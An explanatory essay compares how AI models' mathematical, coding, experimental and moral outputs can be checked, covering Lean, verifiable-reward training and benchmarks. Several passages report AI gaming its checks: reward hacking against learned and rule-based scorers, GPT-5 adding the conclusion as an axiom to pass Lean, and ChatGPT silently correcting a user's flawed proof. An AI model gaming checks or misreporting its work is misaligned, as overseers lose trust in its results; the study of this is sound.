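# Checking AI models' mathematical, empirical and moral outputs: whether the lack of an outside test for morality matters

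## What counts as an external check on an AI model

A large language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People use these models to prove theorems, write software, predict the results of experiments and give advice, including moral advice about whether to report a colleague, what an employer owes its staff or whether a tax is fair. There are established ways to check the theorems, software and predictions. A proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, rejects a formal proof if any step does not follow from the stated axioms. People can test software by running it and a prediction by doing the experiment. There is no agreed procedure for checking a moral output, meaning a model's statement about what is right, wrong, good, bad, fair or owed. Whether this is a reason to distrust models' moral concepts more than their mathematical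 or scientific ones depends on what the established procedures do and what a moral counterpart would have to do.

An external check is a test that is relevant to the subject matter of an output, does not depend on the judgement being tested, and can reject the output. The verifier is whatever carries out the check, whether that is a program, an experiment, a person or another model.

An external check must be relevant to the claim being checked, which is easy to overlook. A spelling checker is independent of a model's mathematical judgement and rejects plenty of text, but it doesn't test the mathematics. Moral arguments usually contain testable factual premises, so it is easy to mistake a test of a premise for a test of the moral conclusion. Suppose a model states that capital punishment is wrong because it does not deter murder. Criminologists can study deterrence, and their results may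 overturn the premise without settling whether capital punishment is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* points out that people can agree that capital punishment has no general deterrent value and still disagree about whether it is ever justified, since some think it fits certain crimes whatever its consequences.

Checks on a model's answer vary in how independent they are of the model. A model that rereads and approves its own answer adds very little, because whatever caused a mistake may also cause it to miss the mistake. A second model trained on much the same text is a somewhat better check, and a person who has solved the problem by a different method is better still. A human can therefore count as an external check. But if a model learned its moral views from human writing, a person who shares those views may agree with it only because the model copied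 people like them.

A check must be able to reject an output, and *UI-Mate* (2026) defines this requirement exactly. The paper describes a model that operates computers through their graphical interface. Each training task comes with a small program that inspects the state of the computer. The program must return 0 on the task's starting state and 1 on a state in which the task is complete. A program that returned 1 on both would be useless as a check, however sophisticated its code.

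Many verifiers can show that an answer is wrong but cannot certify that it is right. Unit tests, for example, run code on sample inputs with known outputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats passing the public tests as necessary for correctness but not sufficient. If the tests are sound, a failure proves the code is wrong, while a pass is only some evidence that it is right. The paper also uses a language model as a verifier and has it search for errors, on the ground that certifying a solution is a stronger claim than finding a specific fault in it. The model may still reject valid solutions.

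### Outputs, concepts and reliability

A check tests an output, but people often want to trust more than one output. A mathematician building on a theorem that a model has proved needs only that proof to be valid. But someone who uses a model to screen job applications for unfair treatment relies on a learned concept, a distinction the model acquired in training and uses in its outputs, such as "prime", "toxic" or "unfair".

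Correct outputs are limited evidence of which concept a model has learned. A model that had learned "odd and not divisible by three" instead of "prime" would classify every whole number from 5 to 24 correctly, but it would mistake 25 for a prime.

A model's general reliability in a domain is the share of its outputs that are right across all the cases it will be given, most of which nobody will check. To estimate that share, someone has to check a sample and then argue that the unchecked cases resemble it. For moral outputs, it is unclear where the checked answers would come from.

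### Training against a verifier

Developers also use checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. When developers train a model from human feedback, the score usually comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant that replaces the reward model with a verification function. The function gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and no reward otherwise.

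The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out the loop in detail. The model receives a question and writes 16 separate answers to it. A rule then scores each answer. For a mathematics problem the model has to put its final result in a marked box, where a program can compare it with the known result; for a programming problem, the system runs the code against prepared test cases. (A second reward, with equal weight, covers layout.) The training algorithm next compares each answer with the rest of its group:

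A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i and A_i is its "advantage". Suppose that, ignoring layout, 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, while limiting how much the model changes at once. If all 16 answers fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

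DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a correct number earned it even if the reasoning was unsound.

Flattering output can raise a learned scorer's marks but not those of a program that checks whether tests pass, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training. Such a program can still be wrong, however. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic faults in programs that grade mathematics, code and structured commands, and found that optimising against the faulty programs produced behaviour with high reward and low correctness.

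A good verifier does not guarantee a reliable model. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. After nearly 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward was 0.752 on training problems but had fallen to 0.539 on problems held back from training. Programs earned part of the reward just for compiling, so neither figure is the share of programs that were correct. The gap still shows that a model can get better at earning a verifier's reward on familiar problems without getting better at the task.

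DeepSeek-AI had no rule for scoring helpfulness and harmlessness, so it went back to reward models. One was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by the company's earlier model DeepSeek-V3, and the other on 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. The company used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use may lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the developers wanted. Training on rubrics, where a judge model scores each answer against a weighted list of criteria, makes the scoring more structured, but it still depends on the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that agreement with a better judge does not establish correctness.

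### Two rewards in one experiment

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows a rare direct comparison between mathematical and moral training. Wang, Yao and colleagues wanted a model to behave the same way however a request is worded. They trained a single model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on a mixture of safety prompts, school mathematics and moral scenarios, and published the reward function for each.

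In mathematics, a program extracts the model's boxed answer and compares it symbolically with the known answer. A match earns +2.5, and a wrong or unreadable answer earns −1.0.

An open-ended moral answer goes to a language model instead. This judge receives the scenario, the answer and the dataset's evaluation criteria, and must output YES if the answer satisfies the criteria or NO if it violates them. The reward depends on the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the judge's probability for YES minus the logarithm of its probability for NO. The reward is +2.5 for log-odds of 1.0 or more, −1.0 for log-odds of −0.5 or less, and −0.5 for anything in between. According to the appendix, the judge is the model in training, but according to the main text it is a frozen copy of Qwen-2.5-14B, the model that training started from. The judge is therefore either the model itself or an earlier version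 of it.

In mathematics, a reward of +2.5 means that the model's result equals the known result, while in the moral task the same reward means that a language model judge assigned YES at least 2.7 times the probability of NO. That ratio measures the judge's confidence that the answer fits criteria somebody else supplied. The criteria could be mistaken, or the judge could misread them, and the reward would be the same. By the definition above, the moral reward can reject answers, but it has little independence.

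Using a program instead of a model as the grader would not necessarily solve this problem. Wang and colleagues also trained on multiple-choice moral questions, which a program grades against an answer key, just as it grades arithmetic. But the moral key records somebody's view of the right option. People wrote the mathematical key too, but anyone who doubts an entry can redo the calculation without consulting its author. A program can also be a very poor verifier. In a stress test, the researchers replaced the judge on open-ended prompts with a rule that gave full reward for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry". With ordinary training, the model soon earned nearly the full reward, but evaluation by a stricter judge showed that it had not become safer.

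Because the rewards are unequal in quality, the method pulls a model's performance on open-ended prompts towards its performance on the versions a program can grade. On moral scenarios built differently from those in training, the share in which the model got every version right rose from 14.71% to 47.79%. The open-ended versions were graded by GPT-4.1, a separate and stronger model that is a more independent verifier than the one used in training. The result is good evidence that the model's answers became steadier across wordings, but a model with steady, mistaken moral views could do just as well if GPT-4.1 made the same mistakes.

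For comparison, Wang and colleagues tried an older method that penalises any gap between versions, which a model can satisfy by getting worse at the versions it handles well. On familiar prompts, the method lowered the same measure only from 64.60% to 60.71% in mathematics, but from 34.31% to 7.15% on moral scenarios. They attribute the difference to programs being able to grade most of the mathematics.

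### Moral concepts inside the network

Looking for moral concepts in the network itself might avoid the trouble with outputs. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to detect some feature of the text. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on small open models, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, and reached 100% accuracy on a small set of held-out sentences at some layer of the network. The six directions the probes found were distinct but related. Their average similarity was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts.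 Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that emotional charge might explain part of this similarity, but the models clearly do more than register that a text is about morality.

None of this shows that the concepts are correct. Psychologists drew up the categories, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the sentences from hand-written examples, so even a perfect probe would recover only a human classification. A further test used 30 vignettes sorted by human respondents. It gave directions that agreed weakly with the originals, but this too was a comparison with human labels. The labels also identify the topic of a sentence, not whether the action it describes is right. In one of the study's dilemmas, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. A probe can tell that sentence from a neutral one, but the study provides no evidence on whether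 the nurse acted rightly. A researcher who built a probe for "prime" would also need labels, but could compute them by division. Another limit would apply even to primes. As Reblitz-Richardson notes, a probe finds where information is readable in a network, but the network may not use that information when it writes an answer.

### What a moral check would have to track

A moral verifier needs a target, and philosophers disagree about what the target is, or whether there is one.

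The stronger form of moral realism holds that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. (The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats this independence as an extra commitment that only some accounts make. The common core is that moral claims purport to report facts and that some succeed.) On the stronger view, a check has to respond to the moral facts themselves, and unanimous approval would not be enough. Jonathan Dancy's *Moral realism* (2011) compares this to a bomb, which people cannot make safe by agreeing that it is safe.

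According to constructivism, the outcome of a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement determines what is morally true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) contrasts this with realism using Christine Korsgaard's view. She thinks moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, whereas realists think the procedures are correct because they track truths that already exist. For a constructivist, checking a model's moral answer would only require establishing that the right procedure yields it.

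The third view, non-cognitivism, holds that moral claims express attitudes such as approval and disapproval, not beliefs that could be true or false in any substantial sense. If it is correct, there are no moral facts to check a model's output against, but some tests still apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes R. M. Hare's version, in which moral judgements are prescriptions addressed to everyone, so anyone who calls an act wrong is committed to calling every relevantly similar act wrong. A model that condemned one lie and excused a relevantly similar one would fail by that standard.

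## What a proof assistant checks in a model's mathematics

Philosophers disagree about the nature of mathematical truth too, but mathematicians can check a proof without settling that question, because they largely agree on which conclusions follow from which premises. A proof assistant automates this checking. Writing a formal proof used to be slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days. Nobody is going to read that much code, so the value of such a proof depends on what it means for a proof assistant to accept it.

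### How Lean checks a proof

Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, used an example in their prompts that is small enough to follow completely. The premises are that the cat is blue, and that anyone who is blue is nice. In Lean they become two axioms, with the names T1 and R1:

T1 : Blue Cat

R1 : for every x, Blue x → Nice x

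The theorem is "Nice Cat", and its entire proof is the expression "R1 Cat T1". Lean treats R1 as a function that takes any object and a proof that the object is blue, and returns a proof that the object is nice. Giving it Cat and T1 therefore produces a proof of "Nice Cat". The kernel, the small program at Lean's core, works out what the expression proves and compares that with the theorem. It would reject "R1 Cat" alone, because that proves only that *if* the cat is blue then it is nice.

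Longer proofs are larger expressions of the same kind. People and models rarely write them out in full. Instead they use tactics, which are commands that search for a suitable expression. A tactic may contain mistakes, but the kernel checks any expression it produces. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and it accepts a lucky guess if every step is valid.

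The cat's niceness depends on two premises that somebody asserted, but a mathematical proof in Lean should depend only on the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. Whether those axioms are true is a separate question. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If an author leaves a gap in a proof by writing the placeholder "sorry", the gap appears in the list as an extra axiom. Everything else in a proof comes from definitions and earlier theorems, many of them in Mathlib, a shared library that Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

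### The Riemann hypothesis and Buzzard's four questions

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It is the conjecture that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. If it is true, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is as accurate as it could be.

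On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean with no comments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A four-page note sketches the ideas, but there is no paper. A prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

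Eight days earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena, the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about such a release. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities went through all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

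Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, since a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed, but Lean would reject any attempted proof of it.

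Alpöge's final theorem uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the release, so nobody had written it with this proof in mind. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and people reread the definitions by hand after the release. The statement excludes the trivial zeros and the point where the zeta function becomes infinite, and requires every other zero to have real part 1/2.

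Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Understanding the formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional "sporadic" groups. He argued that the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is right. This is decent evidence because many mistakes would make the statement false and impossible to prove, but the proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier.

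Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper.

A computer does the compiling, but some proofs need a powerful one. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until the company had lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people have compiled the Riemann library, and all obtained the same exported proof.

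Code that compiles may still prove something other than what its last line appears to state. A file somewhere in the 17 million lines could redefine the zeta function or change how Lean interprets a symbol. A tool called comparator guards against this. Somebody first writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, so that malicious code can do no harm, and exports the result. It runs the exported proof through the kernel and checks that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. The Lean Language Reference calls this the gold standard for proofs that may be written to mislead, among which it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a trusted file that stated the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool both found that the theorem proved matched this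 statement exactly.

The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel, which is itself a program. In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed two bugs that could make it accept a proof of any theorem, including a false one. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect comparator, according to the release note *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference. The other bug did affect comparator, and Ramana Kumar exploited it in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report, according to their own account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independently written kernel called nanoda did not have this bug. But a single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two kernels at once, according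 to the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), also in the Lean Language Reference, and Kumar had demonstrated this with a bug in nanoda.

Using more kernels makes such an attack harder. Lean's official kernel and several checkers by other authors, in different programming languages, all accepted the Riemann proof. For two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, there was also a formal proof that, assuming set theory, they accept no invalid proofs.

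Machine checks thus settled whether the library compiles, whether it proves Mathlib's statement and, to a very high standard, whether it exploits a bug, but people had to judge whether that statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the draft. The Lean proof is vastly longer, yet the communities certified it in a day, which shows how much the machines added.

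They certified that the theorem is true but did not explain why. Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Mathematicians can use the theorem without that explanation, but they need it to extend the method.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Most mathematics still comes with a written argument, which a successful Lean check may not cover. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 that product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When the user asked for this argument in Lean, the model corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof. The Lean check correctly passed the new proof, but that was no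 evidence for the argument the user had submitted.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. To control a certain function, the written proof's estimate uses four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean version uses five and a different infinite sum. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. That result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a few experts from reading one statement carefully and getting it right.

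A worse failure is to assume the conclusion. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two Lean versions of the same logic problem. One derives the conclusion from the premises, while the other lists the conclusion as an axiom, h3, and proves it by citing h3. Lean accepts both, and it would accept the second even if the conclusion didn't follow from the premises.

In ordinary mathematics this trick is easy to catch, because h3 would appear in the list of axioms next to Lean's three standard ones. But when a problem is stated in English, its premises have to become axioms too. The list then contains both h3 and the genuine premises, and someone has to compare it with the English to see that h3 doesn't belong. An argument about what an employer owes its staff would have the same weakness.

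Kim and colleagues tested whether models do this when they can. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and ran each condition three times. In the main set-up, a model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in one go. In some runs it could answer true, false or uncertain. In others the researchers told it which answer to prove, once in each direction, and allowed it to report failure. The most tempting version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

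Between 87% and 99% of the models' code compiled, depending on the condition, but when they could not prove the answer assigned to them they usually reported failure. When they could choose their answer, 94–98% of their definite answers were correct. Kim and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, examine 124 cases in which a valid proof supported a wrong answer, and it judged that 95 of them used a faithful translation. The hint seemed to make unfaithful translations more common. They accounted for 34.7% of these errors with the hint and 16.0% without it, though those percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases. Kim and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of systematic gaming.

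Results were less reassuring when the researchers split the task into two stages. The first stage fixed the axioms and the theorem, and the second had to supply the proof without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage anyway, in 107 of 909 runs. Removing faulty problems left 105 of these cases, and in 59 of them the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can detect added axioms by comparing the two stages.

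DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the axioms, but it made errors in the first stage, where they are harder to see. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The problem does not state that those Games were in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last Olympics, which made the premise and conclusion identical, although it had noted in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. The judge missed this error. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". The finding of no systematic gaming therefore covers only what the detection methods could pick up in two models from 2025 on short puzzles.

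### How often formal statements go wrong

Developers test theorem-proving models on benchmarks, which are collections of problems already translated into Lean. If the translations are faulty, valid proofs can produce a misleading score. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited 13 released versions of five widely used benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in total. They wrote programs that search for typical mistakes, many of which come from Lean's arithmetic conventions. Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers and defines division by zero as 0, so a formula that looks right on paper may mean something else in Lean.

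The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a person would have to check, and the same fault can be counted several times because the versions overlap. For 398 findings there was mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or assumptions that contradict one another, which make any theorem trivially provable. Half of these (199) are cases where one version of one benchmark, ProverBench, used axioms it should not have. Faults are common enough to matter, but we can't tell from these counts what share of problems is faulty.

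These faults can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the problems they came from, and repairing them lowered the pass rates. Similarly, the AI system Aristotle solved a version of a Paul Erdős problem, number 124 in a public database, that was weaker than Erdős had intended. The mistake had gone unnoticed until the system found a trivial proof.

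*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, examined proofs that developers had released, checking separately whether the proofs were valid and whether their formal statements matched the original problems. All 635 proofs from the models DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B were valid. Under a stricter standard, which does not let proofs rely on Lean's compiler for calculations, 11 of Kimina's 197 failed and all of DeepSeek's passed. But an automatic score for how well the formal statement matches the original problem flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items on one benchmark as mismatches. The score is a crude measure of text similarity. Its mismatch rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one that experts had found by hand, though two methods can agree on a rate and disagree about which items are wrong. A third developer's "released proofs", for Goedel-Prover-V2, were the problem statements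 with "sorry" where the proofs should have been.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems to translate 227 university-level statements into Lean and had two language models judge whether the translations kept their meaning. One system that could use tools, including Lean's compiler, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejections were real errors. Most of the increase in this system's compilation rate from using tools came from compiler feedback, but nearly half of that gain failed the judges' test of meaning. Newer models translate much better. A later review of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 found that only 4 of 54 rejections were translation errors, and most of the rest were mistakes by the judge.

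Translation errors are becoming rarer, but Lean cannot detect those that remain. The tools that look for them either catch only certain mechanical faults or rely on another model's judgement. Someone still has to decide what the theorem was meant to state. In mathematics this is usually a small task compared with checking the proof. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, points out that the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short even though its proof is beyond most people. Mathematicians can also test a definition by its consequences. Maier reports that Alpöge's theorem, combined with an earlier formalisation, yields Robin's inequality, a claim about sums of divisors that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib's definition had been seriously wrong, that derivation would probably have failed.

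A proof assistant provides an extremely strong external check on a single theorem with a well-understood statement, but it doesn't guarantee the next argument that Claude writes in ordinary prose. People still have to judge whether the formal definitions capture the intended concepts, and the specialists who read Mathlib's definition of the zeta function agreed on that. Miranda suggests that most of what people care about, including values and even love, could be expressed mathematically. If that is right, a proof assistant could check deductions about fairness. Someone would first have to judge whether the formal definition of "fair" captures what fairness is, and people disagree about that far more than about the zeta function.

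## What running code and doing experiments check

A Lean proof that a sorting program works covers every list anyone could give it, whereas running the program checks only the lists somebody tried. Most software and all of experimental science depend on this weaker kind of check. But it shows how an actual machine or chemical behaves, while a proof shows only what follows from a description of it.

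### Tests sample a program's behaviour

Suppose a model has to write a function that puts a list of numbers in ascending order. Its code turns the list into a set, which is a collection without repeats, and then sorts the set. A developer tries four cases:

[3, 1, 2] → [1, 2, 3]

[9, −4, 0] → [−4, 0, 9]

[5] → [5]

[] → []

All four outputs are right, but the function turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2], dropping one of the 2s. If the list holds a shop's payments for the day, two customers' payments of the same amount become one.

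More tests would help only if some of them contained repeats. A developer who generates 1,000 random lists of five numbers, each between 1 and 1,000,000, will probably miss the fault. Each list contains ten pairs of numbers, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so about one list in 100,000 has a repeat. The 1,000 lists together have roughly a 1% chance of including one. If the numbers run only from 1 to 10, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat, and the fault shows up almost at once. The developer also needs a good check on the output. [1, 2] would pass a test that checks only for ascending order, and so would the output of a program that returned an empty list every time.

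The same limits apply to the tests that developers use to rank AI models. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users and developers reported in open-source software projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The system then runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, and tests that already passed and should still pass. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the tasks are flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also points out that the original developers wrote their tests to validate one specific change, so a different but valid solution may fail them.

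Projects also have standards that no test covers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much difference this makes. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 patches that people had written and the projects had adopted. Nobody told them which patches came from AI.

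The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had previously been adopted. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

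Some of the rejected patches did not solve the reported problem or broke other code. The tests had missed these faults, as with the sorting function. Other patches worked, but the maintainers objected that the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Running the code can't test for these objections, since verbose code can do exactly what concise code does. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality.

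The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Each model also had only one attempt, while human developers revise their work after feedback, and METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. The study does show that code can pass the tests and still not belong in the project. Whether it belongs depends on judgements about which skilled people disagree, as the rejected human patches show. So even in programming, which people often cite as the standard example of a checkable field, part of what makes an answer good depends on judgement.

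How much a reviewer can learn from a passed check may also depend on who wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) asked people how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed a project's automatic checks. When the change only added tests, 79.5% were likely to accept it from a human and 61.5% from an AI. The drop was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without altering what it does. For these, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. The survey measured attitudes, not faults in the code, so part of the gap may be prejudice. But it could also be reasonable. A reviewer needs some idea of how the author tends to go wrong to generalise from tested cases to untested ones, and most reviewers know more about how people go wrong than about how AIs do.

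### Why a failed prediction has more than one explanation

An experiment, too, covers only the cases tried, and it is harder to interpret. A scientific hypothesis rarely predicts anything by itself. It does so together with auxiliary assumptions, which are the further beliefs about instruments, materials and background theory that the prediction relies on. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and O is the predicted observation, then:

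(H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies O

When O fails to appear, it follows only that at least one item in the brackets is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Pigliucci (2012), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, illustrates it from astronomy. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system and the planets on circular orbits. Kepler improved the theory by making the orbits elliptical but kept the Sun at the centre. Galileo's critics objected that his telescope was largely untested, a complaint Pigliucci considers reasonable for the time.

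Quine went further than Duhem by arguing that people could respond to a failed prediction by changing any of their connected beliefs, even logic in principle. According to Pigliucci, Duhem would probably have agreed that no hypothesis can be tested alone, but not that people can always save a favourite hypothesis by adjusting something else.

How much a failed prediction counts against a hypothesis depends on how secure the auxiliary assumptions are. Take a hypothesis with a 50% chance of being true, and let the prediction fail whenever the hypothesis or any auxiliary is false. If there is an independent 95% chance that all the auxiliaries hold, the probability that the hypothesis is true after a failure is:

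(0.5 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.05

The numerator is the chance that the hypothesis is true and an auxiliary is to blame, and the denominator is the chance that the prediction fails. The failure has almost refuted the hypothesis. If the chance that the auxiliaries hold is only 60%, the hypothesis still has a probability of about 29% after the same failure, and giving it up would be premature. Scientists can improve the chance that the auxiliaries hold by testing them separately, for example by trying an instrument on a sample of known composition.

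Researchers don't always treat a failed experiment as a refutation, and a project from October 2026 shows why. Google DeepMind and the chemistry company Molecule.one had the model Gemini 4 Argon look for a new chemical reaction. It took three days to arrive at a concept, and a plan for 384 experiments followed a week later. The first experiments did not give the expected result, according to a Ukrainian news report, *ИИ спланировал 384 химических эксперимента за 30 минут* ("AI planned 384 chemical experiments in 30 minutes"). Yet the partners reported a confirmed process after 31 days, according to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*.

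### One hypothesis in the laboratory

Molecule.one's earlier project with OpenAI is better documented. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) is about Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms the carbon–nitrogen bonds common in medicines. The reaction has historically worked badly between a primary sulfonamide, a chemical group found in many drugs, and a boronic acid. Chemists measure success by yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum the ingredients could produce.

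The model GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals in three phases. According to OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, chemists first asked it broadly whether some strategy might improve some class of reaction. After each phase, they reviewed the highest-ranked proposals and passed a few on with suggestions. They finally chose four to test in the laboratory, and one was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO to the sulfonamide reaction.

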